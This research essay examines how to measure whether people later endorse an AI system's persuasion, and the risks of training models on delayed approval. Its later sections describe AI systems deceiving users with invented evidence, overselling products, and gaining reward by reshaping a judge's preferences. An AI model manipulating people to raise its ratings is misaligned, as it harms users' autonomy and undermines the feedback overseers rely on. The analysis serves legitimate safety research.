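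The comparison is only useful if the two judgments are independent. If a participant rejects the influence after seeing the raters' labels, she may just be agreeing with the raters. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) has a design that could help measure this effect. Participants talked with the same manipulative AI system through either an ordinary chat window or one that labelled the system's tactics, and then rated its advice.

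A follow-up study could show some people their unmarked transcript and others a version with the raters' labels. A third, small group could see the same labels on randomly chosen honest passages, and researchers would tell them afterwards that the labels were false. If false labels led to as much rejection as real ones, people would be responding to the labels rather than to what the system did.

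No study appears to have collected both transcript ratings and delayed endorsement of an AI system's influence from the same people. *Tailored to you* (2026) came close to measuring delayed endorsement. After five days of conversations with an AI system, participants said whether they regretted sharing personal information with it and whether they would do so again. However, they were judging their own conduct rather than how the system influenced them.

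The 2026 contest came closer. Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the transcripts, had participants rate their partner right after the conversation, and asked for their opinions on the same policies five to ten months later. But they didn't ask in the follow-up whether people accepted how their partner had persuaded them. Other researchers can't easily find this out themselves, because the UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow the team to share most of the transcripts. Many contain personal data, and transcripts paired with measured changes in opinion could be used to train more persuasive models.

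## Sources of error and costs of delayed surveys

A survey weeks after a conversation is open to errors that a same-day survey avoids. Some participants don't return, news in the meantime can change people's views, and earlier surveys can affect later answers. The conversation's remaining effect is also smaller by then, so researchers need many more participants to detect it.

### People who do not come back

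Suppose 1,000 people learn that an AI system deceived them about the traffic charge, and 600 of them don't mind. If 80% of those 600 answer the follow-up but only 40% of the others do, researchers will hear from 480 people who don't mind and 160 who do. Measured approval will be 75% instead of 60%. Attrition usually makes a manipulative system look better in this way, although it could do the reverse if angry people are more eager to respond.

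Return rates in published follow-ups have mostly been nearly equal across groups. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, 81.2% to 81.3% of each of the three groups answered the final survey. In their earlier test about social media, only 52% to 66% answered each survey, but the two groups' response rates never differed by more than 1.5 percentage points.

Even when dropout rates are equal, results can be biased if people leave one group out of boredom and the other out of anger. Velez and colleagues therefore checked whether 20 characteristics, such as age and earlier opinions, predicted returning differently in each group. They found no sign of this, but if they had, they would have reweighted the answers. For example, if people who distrust AI return half as often as everyone else, each one who does return is counted twice. Reweighting corrects only for what researchers have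 recorded, so they should ask for a quick approval rating right after any disclosure, before the angriest people leave.

Bounding shows how much difference the missing people could make. Hackenburg and colleagues used it alongside reweighting for their follow-up after five to ten months. In a common version by the economist David Lee, researchers remove people from the group with the higher return rate until the rates match. Suppose 800 of 1,000 honestly persuaded people return and 560 of them approve (70%), while 700 of 1,000 deceived people return and 350 approve (50%). Removing 100 approvers from the honest group lowers its approval to 66%, while removing 100 non-approvers instead raises it to 80%. The true gap among people who would return whether they were deceived or persuaded honestly is between 16 and 30 points, provided that deception never makes anyone more likely to return.

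A simple way to handle dropout is to assume that everyone who left went back to their original opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their 2025 experiments for the 2% to 4% of participants who dropped out during a session, and it barely changed the results. The assumption would matter more in a long follow-up. If 69% of participants returned, a remaining effect of 1.9 points among them would shrink to about 1.3 points across the full sample.

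Inconsistent exclusions can distort results much as attrition does. *Science* has published a warning about the 2024 study in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conspiracy beliefs stayed lower for two months. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers told the journal that they had applied the screening criteria inconsistently in the paper and the published analysis. They have since posted a correction archive. Their finding of no decay therefore needs more caution than its prominence suggests.

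### Answers that the survey itself shapes

Every survey about the traffic charge reminds people of the charge and leaves them with an answer they can remember later. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after each message from an AI persuader. They warn that repeated questions can change behaviour and may encourage people to settle on an answer. In a follow-up, this would make a new opinion seem more durable than it is. A control group that takes the same surveys doesn't fully solve the problem, because its members have no new opinion to remember.

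Researchers can measure how much the rating right after the conversation affects later answers by letting a random half of participants skip it. If 4 points of persuasion remain after a month among people who gave that rating and only 2 among those who skipped it, the rating caused half of the apparent persistence.

People may also repeat an answer because they don't want to look fickle. This inflates persistence, and also approval if they are embarrassed to admit that a chatbot fooled them. Misremembering their former opinion adds to the problem. One remedy is to ask different questions about the same opinion on each date. Velez and colleagues measured support for a universal basic income with three items, including one about paying every adult $1,500 a month and another about guaranteeing everyone enough to live on. A study could use one item in the spring and another in the autumn, as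 long as the control group gets the same items.

Participants may give the answer they think researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI system would try to persuade them. If some reported being persuaded to please the researchers, then forgot about it by the follow-up, the measured immediate effect would be too large and the retention share too small. Disclosure reverses this pressure, because participants who have just read that the study concerns manipulation can guess that they are supposed to disapprove.

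Costello and colleagues cite evidence that demand effects are not a serious problem in online experiments, but a question asked right after a confession of deception is an unusually strong hint about the answer researchers expect. In 2018, the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth proposed a test in which researchers openly tell one random group that they expect high answers and another that they expect low ones. If the two groups' approval differs by only 3 points, a subtler hint is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap in approval between honesty and deception.

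### Chance and the news

Regression to the mean is the drift from extreme ratings toward average ones that could have looked like persuasion in the study of moral judgments. It happens because ratings vary from day to day for no particular reason. If the average rating is μ and a person's two ratings correlate at r, someone who first answers x will on average answer:

μ + r(x − μ)

If the average score is 50 in both surveys and the correlation between them is 0.8, people who score 20 the first time will average 26 the second time, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. A study that recruited only opponents of the charge and had no control group would report this regression to the mean as a 6-point persuasion effect. Costello and colleagues had no control group in their conspiracy experiments, because beliefs in earlier control groups had barely changed. However, they randomly chose which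 side the model argued, so regression to the mean can't explain why the two groups' beliefs moved in opposite directions.

Regression to the mean also affects surveys that ask only people who changed their minds whether they approve of how they were influenced. Suppose 45% of the treated group and 15% of the control group move at least 10 points toward supporting the charge. About a third of the treated group's movers would probably have moved anyway, and their ratings are likely to drift back. If researchers follow up only the movers, persuasion will therefore seem less durable than it is, and they will ask some people to approve of an influence that never happened. They can avoid both errors by following up everyone, including the control group.

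News reaches both groups, so a control group removes its average effect unless the news affects the groups differently. For example, if a newspaper reveals that the hospital study about asthma is fake, only the deceived group learns that someone lied to it. The resulting bias can go in either direction.

The effects of the delay can also be hard to separate from those of calendar time. Hackenburg and colleagues held their conversations between October 2025 and May 2026 and surveyed everyone again in September. People with a ten-month delay had therefore taken part in different experiments from those with a five-month delay, and had lived through different events between the conversation and the survey. To separate the two effects, researchers can stagger the conversations over several months and randomly assign each person's delay. The same news event will then occur a week after the conversation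 for some people and three months after it for others.

### Wording the endorsement question

"Are you glad you changed your mind?" assumes that the person changed her mind. Asking whether the conversation changed it isn't much more reliable. Moore and colleagues warn of response substitution, in which people answer a different question from the one they were asked. A supporter of the charge might say that the conversation made her more favourable just to express her support. Moore and colleagues recommend a counterfactual format, such as asking her to rate the charge now and then estimate how she would have rated it without the conversation.

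Questions that ask people to agree or disagree have another weakness, because some people agree with almost anything. "I accept how the AI system influenced me" would therefore get too much approval, and "I object to how the AI system influenced me" too little. A better question offers the alternatives directly:

> Was the way the AI system tried to influence you acceptable, unacceptable, or do you not mind either way?

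Researchers should randomize the order of the answer options and ask the same question of a control group who had a neutral chat. If 15% of this control group call a conversation about travel unacceptable, then 15% disapproval after a persuasive conversation is little evidence that people object to the persuasion.

### How many people a follow-up needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the effect, δ, and the standard deviation of the ratings, σ:

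n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

A study with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. With that power, a two-sided 5% significance level and a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting the immediate effect of 12.9 points in the UK policy contest requires 59 people per group. Detecting the 1.9 points that remained at the follow-up requires 2,715 people per group.

| Difference to detect | Answers needed per group | Recruits per group if 60% return |
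|---|---|---|
| 12.9 points, same day | 59 | Not applicable |
| 1.9 points, months later | 2,715 | 4,525 |
| 1.9 points, adjusted for first ratings | 1,385 | 2,309 |
| 70% approval against 60% | 353 | 589 |

The third row assumes that first and later ratings correlate at 0.7, in which case adjusting for the first rating halves the required sample. The last row is more encouraging for using later judgment as ground truth, because detecting a 10-point difference in approval takes far fewer people than detecting the small part of a belief change that remains.

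Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, which is a reasonable guide to costs. If the first session takes 25 minutes, the follow-up takes five, and the panel company charges a fee of one third of the payments, a first session costs £6.67 and a follow-up £1.33. Detecting an effect of 12.9 points on the day then costs about £790 for both groups. Detecting an effect of 1.9 points months later takes 9,050 first sessions and 5,430 follow-ups, which cost about £67,600.

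Most of that money pays for first sessions, including those with people who don't return for the follow-up. If better pay raised the return rate from 60% to 80%, researchers would save about £15,000 on recruitment. They could then add up to £2 to each follow-up payment without spending more overall, and they would have less attrition to correct for.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues planned a delayed survey and then cancelled it. They had emailed 4.97 million registered voters, of whom 4,423 joined their chatbot platform. After four weeks of getting used to the platform, 3,160 entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 used a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on universal basic income in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. The other 1,738 used an ordinary chatbot, and 632 of these had one openly persuasive conversation about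 basic income during the final survey.

The overt conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the covert effect of 0.034. In a hypothetical vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, these shifts would correspond to about 21 and 1 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk of AI persuasion to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into long political conversations.

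Part of the tenfold difference may be due to timing. Participants rated the policy minutes after the overt conversation, whereas the chatbot's covert remarks could be up to eight weeks old. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the policy in the last 24 hours, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the last week. The researchers didn't assign these groups at random, but the pattern is consistent with the effect fading. If the overt effect faded as in the 2025 UK experiments, about 0.14 would remain after a month, which is still about four times the covert effect.

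The second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, would have tested this. Velez and colleagues say they did not run it "due to the small effect size at the initial endline". That was sensible for the covert effect, because half of 0.034 would have been impossible to distinguish from zero with this sample. But it also meant that nobody measured how long the much larger overt effect lasted. Following up the 1,412 people needed for that comparison would have cost at most about $14,000 at the $10 per person paid for the final survey.

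Cancelling follow-ups after small first results also biases the wider literature. Large first effects are partly due to chance, and that part doesn't recur at follow-up. If researchers follow up only their largest effects, published retention shares will tend to be too low.

The experiment is also relevant to endorsement surveys. People who had the overt conversation were 1.55 standard deviations more inclined than those who had a neutral chat to think that the assistant was trying to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert persuasion raised this suspicion by only 0.13 standard deviations, so without disclosure, most covertly persuaded participants would have had little idea what a question about approval referred to. These participants were also slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it.

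### When to tell people they were misled

Researchers who study deception have to tell participants the truth at some point, and every choice of timing has a drawback. If they reveal the deception immediately, the follow-up survey measures the combined effect of the deception and the disclosure. If they wait a month, participants spend that month believing something false and may repeat it or act on it.

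The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires researchers to explain deception "as early as is feasible", preferably when a person's participation ends and no later than the end of data collection. Researchers may therefore wait until the follow-up, but they should have a good reason. If they delay or withhold information, they must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of harm. United States federal rules exempt some harmless behavioural experiments from full ethics review, but experiments that deceive people about the study's nature or purpose qualify only if participants agree in advance that researchers may mislead them.

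Published studies have usually debriefed participants early. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, did so at the end of a single session. Costello and colleagues warned people beforehand that information in the study might be inaccurate and, before participants left, corrected everyone the model had misled. This protected participants, but the experiments can't show how long an uncorrected falsehood lasts. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also debriefed people at the end of the first session. The 36% to 42% of the initial persuasive effect that remained a month later was therefore measured after debriefing, and more might have remained without it.

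Disclosure can change more than the belief in question. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) gave some participants information that portrayed the model as politically biased. Participants who saw the stronger version rated the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. An early disclosure could similarly make people less willing to complete a follow-up survey, which would increase attrition.

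Researchers can reduce the conflict by using false claims that nobody is likely to act on, such as an invented study about a traffic charge in a distant town, but people may forgive a trivial lie more easily than a serious one. Researchers should also send the correction to everyone on a fixed date, whether or not they return. About 31% of participants didn't answer the long follow-up to the UK contest, so a disclosure at the end of that survey would not have reached them.

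### New models before the results are in

Long delays also mean that results often describe a model its developer has already replaced. The UK contest used both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 within seven months. By the time Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, Moore and colleagues had tested Claude Opus 4.7, and Velez and colleagues were using Claude Sonnet 5. Models can also change during a study. Costello and colleagues were still collecting data for their fourth experiment when Google upgraded the service they were using from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

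A model can change substantially between updates even when its name stays the same. In the 2025 UK experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. A ten-month survey is too slow to use in deciding whether to release a particular model. It is better suited to questions about people, such as how much their approval depends on honesty, because the answers should change more slowly than the models do.

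### Simulated respondents

Using language models to simulate survey participants would avoid the delay and most of the expense, provided the models responded to persuasion as people do. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary models don't. Their framework, PersuasionTrace, tests simulated people against five leading models and a "naive" persuader that only repeats that the claim is true or false. When an ordinary language model played the person, the naive persuader ranked second out of six. In one example about internet censorship, repetition moved the simulated person by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one.

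Moore and colleagues then built a simulated person with a small network of linked beliefs, which a fixed rule updates after each message. The naive persuader came last against this version. Another language model rated how human the belief changes looked, and gave the new version 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the ordinary simulation 65. But the new version predicted the answers of particular people barely better than the ordinary simulation did, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145.

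A simulation's realism is also poor evidence that it predicts effects correctly. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models simulate 59,508 participants from a climate experiment in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating the interventions' effects were twice as large (around 9 points against 4.4). The prompt that best matched individual answers usually made the effect estimates less accurate. All three models were small and fairly old, so newer ones may do better.

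Other evidence on predicting experimental results with language models is more favourable. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, although experiments involving social norms or ethical dilemmas were harder to predict. The size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, found that models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not consistently match their size. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports that one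 team had to scale down its predictions because they overestimated effects.

Models are also persuaded by different things than people are. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people who had said online which replies changed their view, and found that the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A simulation with these tendencies could easily misjudge a manipulative conversation that worked through fear.

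Delayed approval is even harder to simulate, because it involves forgetting, embarrassment and second thoughts. Moore and colleagues leave the durability of belief change to future work, and there is almost no human data on delayed approval for checking simulations. For now, simulated respondents are most useful before a study, to find confusing questions or choose which conversations to test on people.

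### A costed known-groups design

The following design would test whether later approval distinguishes honest from deceptive persuasion. Every persuaded participant hears a case for the same traffic charge in a distant town, and researchers randomize four things:

| Feature | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Accurate arguments | The same case with an invented hospital study |
| Delay | One week | One month |
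| Disclosure | At the end of the first session | At the follow-up |
| Counter-exposure | An AI system argues against the charge at the follow-up | A neutral chat at the follow-up |

The design has 16 combinations of conditions. At the follow-up, participants rate the charge, have the second conversation and rate the charge again. Those still waiting for the disclosure then receive it, and the others read a reminder. Everyone says whether the influence was acceptable only after this step. Participants in the honest group learn from their disclosure that the system had instructions to persuade and that its claims were accurate.

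An active control group has a neutral first conversation, then the same delays and second conversations as the persuaded groups, so that researchers can measure whether the effects of persuasion persist. Its members also read a persuasive transcript with any false claims marked and judge whether they would accept being influenced that way. Comparing their judgments with those of the persuaded groups shows whether the persuaded groups have become more lenient.

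Researchers need to run a pilot to check that the two cases are equally persuasive and that the deceptive one is deceptive. Prompts alone don't reliably make a model deceptive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, 40.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims for conspiracy theories were false, compared with 3.6% for GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories instead. Researchers should therefore write the false claims themselves, check that they appear in the transcripts and use a version of the model that won't change during the study.

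With 189 answers in each combination, or 3,024 in total, the study could detect a 5-point difference in approval between honest and deceptive persuasion. It could also detect whether delay, disclosure or counter-exposure changes that difference by 10 points. A comparison of two single combinations would likely detect only differences of about 14 points or more. The control group adds 756 people, bringing the total to 3,780. If 75% of participants return, the study needs 5,040 recruits.

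| Item | People | Cost each, with fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1,000 | £6.67 | £6,700 |
| First session | 5,040 | £6.67 | £33,600 |
| Follow-up of 15 minutes | 3,780 | £4.00 | £15,100 |
| Total | | | £55,400 |

Staff, fact-checkers and model use would cost extra. After five weeks, researchers would message all participants, including those who never returned, to correct any false beliefs. They would also commit in advance to running both follow-ups, however small the first effect was.

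## Training models on later judgments

If the known-groups study finds that people asked a month later approve of honest persuasion far more often than of deceptive persuasion, a developer could use delayed approval to audit a finished model. But training the next model to earn that approval would be much riskier.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. An audit measures how many people approve of a model's existing behavior, but training on their approval changes that behavior to raise it. Suppose 70% of people approve after honest conversations and 40% after deceptive ones. In 1% of the deceptive conversations, the model also persuades the person that everyone bends the facts for a good cause, and 90% of these people approve. Such conversations barely affect the audit's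 averages, but training would make them common because they score highest. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one measure both to audit and to train Meta's chatbot. They built a reward model, which predicts how people will rate a response, to estimate how likely users were to mark a response with a heart. It worked well as an audit: across ten versions of the chatbot not directly trained to earn hearts, its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave them. Han and colleagues then made the predicted hearts part of the reward. With the heaviest weighting, users gave 28% more hearts, but the chatbot's scores for helpfulness and safety fell, so more hearts were no longer good evidence of better answers. Optimizing too hard for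 hearts also led to repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

### An AI system that changes its judge

An affectionate sign-off does not change the user's standards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyses a harder case, in which the AI system can change the preferences of the person who judges it.

Their model divides an interaction into H steps. At each step t, the system takes an action aₜ. The person's state of mind at that step is θₜ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. R(a; θ) is the rating that someone in state of mind θ would give to action a. (The full version also takes the person's circumstances into account.) Since ratings of the same action can change with θ, a developer has to choose whose ratings to add up:

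| Objective | Total to maximise, for t from 0 to H − 1 | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ R(aₜ; θ₀) | The person as they were at the start judges every action |
| Real-time reward | Σ R(aₜ; θₜ) | The person judges each action as it happens |
| Final reward | Σ R(aₜ; θ_H) | The person as they are at the end judges every action |

A survey that asks people a month later what they think of a whole conversation measures final reward. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback also resembles final reward, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

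In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once influenced, he rates being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, starting with the original Bob, the totals are:

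| Objective | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories every time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Real-time reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Under real-time reward, the system receives a penalty of 100 the first time it influences Bob, then recovers it from his later enjoyment. Over two steps, influencing him earns less total reward than leaving him alone (0 against 20), but over three steps it earns more. Final reward removes the initial penalty because the influenced Bob also judges the act that changed him. Manipulation then earns more after a single step (100 against 10). This gives the system an incentive to create the manipulated endorser described in the manipulated-endorser objection, and it can follow that incentive without intending any harm.

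Initial reward gives the right answer for Bob, but only because he started out with sensible preferences. If he had already believed in conspiracy theories, the system would keep showing them to him, and would convert him again if he ever stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie started out attached to unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them himself.

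Scoring by the initial self doesn't always prevent influence, either. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that maximises his initial ratings would push him into a poet's life and keep him there, even after he came to hate it.

### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose a condition that avoids choosing between selves. The system may influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing:

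EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π₀; θ) for every θ

Here π is the system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and π₀ is the policy of always doing nothing. EU(π; θ) is the total reward expected from policy π when a person in state of mind θ rates every action. If several policies meet the condition, the developer picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

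Some influence could pass this test. For example, a resident might value accurate traffic counts whether she ends up for or against the charge. But in Bob's case, only inaction passes. The original Bob rates being left alone for three steps at 30 in total, and showing him conspiracy theories even once would reduce that total to −80.

The condition is strict partly because "every θ" includes states of mind that the system could produce but never does. Suppose months of propaganda could make the resident hostile to all official statistics. That version of her would object to the traffic counts, which would rule them out even if nobody ever exposed the real resident to propaganda. The present self must also agree, so people's existing prejudices can rule out an action too. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction meets the condition, developers should ask whether to build the system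 at all.

It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which self is right. Carroll and colleagues replace Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes at the time but welcomes once she has more energy. Her ratings are identical to Bob's, yet many people would want the system to influence Diana and leave Bob alone. No formula that uses only the ratings can do both, so distinguishing the cases requires other information, such as whether the system lied.

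These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The analysis also assumes that developers know how a person would rate every action in every state of mind. Real developers would have to learn these ratings from imperfect feedback, which gives a system more errors to exploit.

### Ratings given after the outcome

An experiment with shopping assistants seems to show the opposite. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training on later ratings made the assistants more honest.

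In the experiment, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and prefers to pay less. The assistant can see the features of three options, but the customer has to ask about them. A conventionally trained assistant is rewarded for the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, so it gets more reward by making a product sound better than it is.

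Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. If the assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution and the customer is 95% sure of it, she expects a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and gives a good rating, but the actual value is −1. Under hindsight simulation, a separate process simulates what happens after she buys, and the judge gives a rating only after seeing the result. The assistant's claim can affect what she buys, but it can't change whether the television has 8K resolution.

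Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models from Meta in this way. With one training method, simulated customers gave the conventionally trained assistant an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the true value of their decisions was −0.71. Training with hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised the true value to 0.18. The true value was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, less capable model simulated the outcomes. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as the assistant can't influence its mistakes.

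They then tested two assistants with 200 people, who each had one shopping task. Participants rated the assistant after deciding what to buy. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met their requirement, asked them for a second rating and let them return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
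| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| True value of the decision (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Both assistants received almost the same first ratings, while their second ratings were more than a point apart. Later judgment therefore passed a known-groups test here, which the second choice between a book and cash had not clearly done. But the test was easy, because the researchers assigned each participant a requirement and then told buyers whether their purchase met it. Buyers needed little reflection to see that the assistant had misled them.

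The study also involved no real delay. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, with no time to forget the conversation, hear from other people or live with the purchase. The feedback used for training came from a larger Llama model playing the customer. In a separate check, that model preferred the same store as most human participants in all ten scenarios tested, and its actions matched theirs 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the model can stand in for people shopping with a clear requirement, but little evidence that it could predict how someone would feel a month after changing their mind about a moral question.

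Some omissions also went unnoticed in hindsight. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained assistant said only a $950 model qualified, although a $770 one did too. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher, which had adjustable racks, and never learned about the cheaper one. The bookselling assistant had also steered people partly by underselling the alternatives. Judges can't penalise this in a later rating unless they learn about the options the customer missed.

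### When hindsight helps

The two papers reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions. In the model used by Liang and colleagues, the customer's preferences don't change. Because θ₀, θ₁ and every later θ are identical, initial, real-time and final reward are identical too, and it doesn't matter which self does the judging. The customer lacks only information, which she gains in hindsight.

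This also explains why the papers differ on delay. Liang and colleagues show that feedback gets closer to the ideal as the judge sees more of what happens. If the judge sees N further steps, the part of the future that remains hidden can change the comparison between two policies by at most:

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is each step's weight relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. In Carroll and colleagues' model, by contrast, waiting longer can help or harm. A longer period lets a system learn that clickbait eventually reduces users' trust, but also gives it time to benefit from changing Bob.

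Training on hindsight is most promising when the later information is independent of the AI system and the person's goals stay the same.

| Question | Is the later information independent? | Do the person's goals stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this television have 8K resolution? | Yes, the buyer can check | Yes |
| Did the hospital study about asthma exist? | Yes, if fact-checkers look for it | Usually |
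| Should the town charge cars? | Partly, but the system may affect which sources people trust | Not necessarily |
| Was it good for me to join a strict religious community? | Partly, since she experiences the life herself | Probably not |

Contested political beliefs often fail the first condition, because the system can prepare people to dismiss accurate corrections. They can also fail the second if the conversation changes how much a person cares about clean air compared with the cost of driving. Changes in values fail the second condition almost by definition. A woman who joins a religious community, for example, may see all the consequences clearly and still judge them by standards she acquired there.

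Developers could separate the factual parts of such questions from the value judgments. Whether traffic fell in other cities doesn't depend on the resident, so a training reward could penalise the system for getting it wrong without counting whether she ends up supporting the charge. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar option, rating each action as the person would if their beliefs were correct. That deals with the invented study, but someone still has to decide which beliefs are correct and where a factual disagreement becomes a difference in values.

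Ratings of real conversations fit this distinction. Sharma and colleagues separately examined conversations with signs that Claude had actually led users astray. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, while those who had acted on the assistant's scripts or moral judgments did so much less often. People who send a message find out how the recipient responds, but a false belief may never be tested so clearly. The comparison is partly circular, though, because the researchers used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify the second group.

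Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between responses. Anthropic had built it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers generated 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that substitute the model's judgment for the user's. Selecting the responses that the preference model scored highest barely changed the rate of such answers. The researchers propose training preference models explicitly on whether a response supports the user's own judgment.

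### Feedback from later behaviour

Developers have begun to train on signals linked to users' later behavior, but these signals mostly indicate continued use. Han and colleagues chose heart reactions as a training signal partly because these predicted whether people would still be using Meta's chatbot in the second week. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. They didn't train directly on whether users stayed active, and they warn that such long-term signals are harder to model.

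Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, also aims for long-term value to users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns rewards from what users did after seeing a recommendation. It combines several signals because no single one fully captures that value. Saving a picture may show that someone found it useful, but people also come back to products they wish they could give up. Neither Meta's nor Pinterest's method involves asking users whether they approve of how the system has influenced them.

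The delay can also be as short as one message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a person's next message as hindsight. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a long explanation and complains, the model re-evaluates its original answer in light of the complaint. Training then lowers the probability of the words that now look like mistakes. This helps with misunderstood instructions, which people notice immediately, but it offers no protection against an invented study that the person believes.

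Immediate feedback can miss effects that audits with longer delays detect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month. A relationship-seeking AI system improved their mood during conversations by 2.5 percentage points more than a relationship-avoiding one. The benefit shrank with repeated use, and there was no lasting improvement in wellbeing. A developer who trained on mood after each conversation would have favoured the relationship-seeking system.

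Later answers aren't always more informative, however. In *Tailored to you*, people who had used a personalised chatbot for five days did not express detectably more regret than people who had used an ordinary one. Over those five days, all groups came to see their chatbot as more competent. If a developer had rewarded each rise in that rating, some of the reward would have reflected only the passage of time.

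Some changes in judgment are noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session included the same six comparisons twice, mixed in with others. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks changed their answers to the same question about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and did so most often when the choice was difficult.

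Random changes in answers partly cancel out across many people, but Keswani and colleagues also found that some participants began to consider fewer facts about the patients. A training method that treated their last answers as the most considered could teach a model their shortcuts. Repeating questions within a session, as Keswani and colleagues did, helps estimate how much answers vary when people have had no time to reconsider.

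### Keeping approval out of the reward

One alternative is to reward a different measure and use people's views about influence as a limit on training. Kanwal and Tran propose this for meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's own preferences may change. The system would try to be useful within limits on how far it may shift a person's beliefs or desires, or create conflict between their short-term wants and long-term values. However, meta-preferences are hard to turn into limits a system can follow, and people may not foresee every technique they would object to.

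Another option is to replace the user's later reaction with the judgment of an overseer who reviews each step beforehand. *MONA* (2025) trains a system on the immediate reward for each action plus the overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action seems for the future. The system gets no extra reward if an action later turns out well, so training does not reinforce hidden plans that take several steps. In the town study, a reviewer would mark down a message containing the invented hospital study, even if the resident would later have approved of it.

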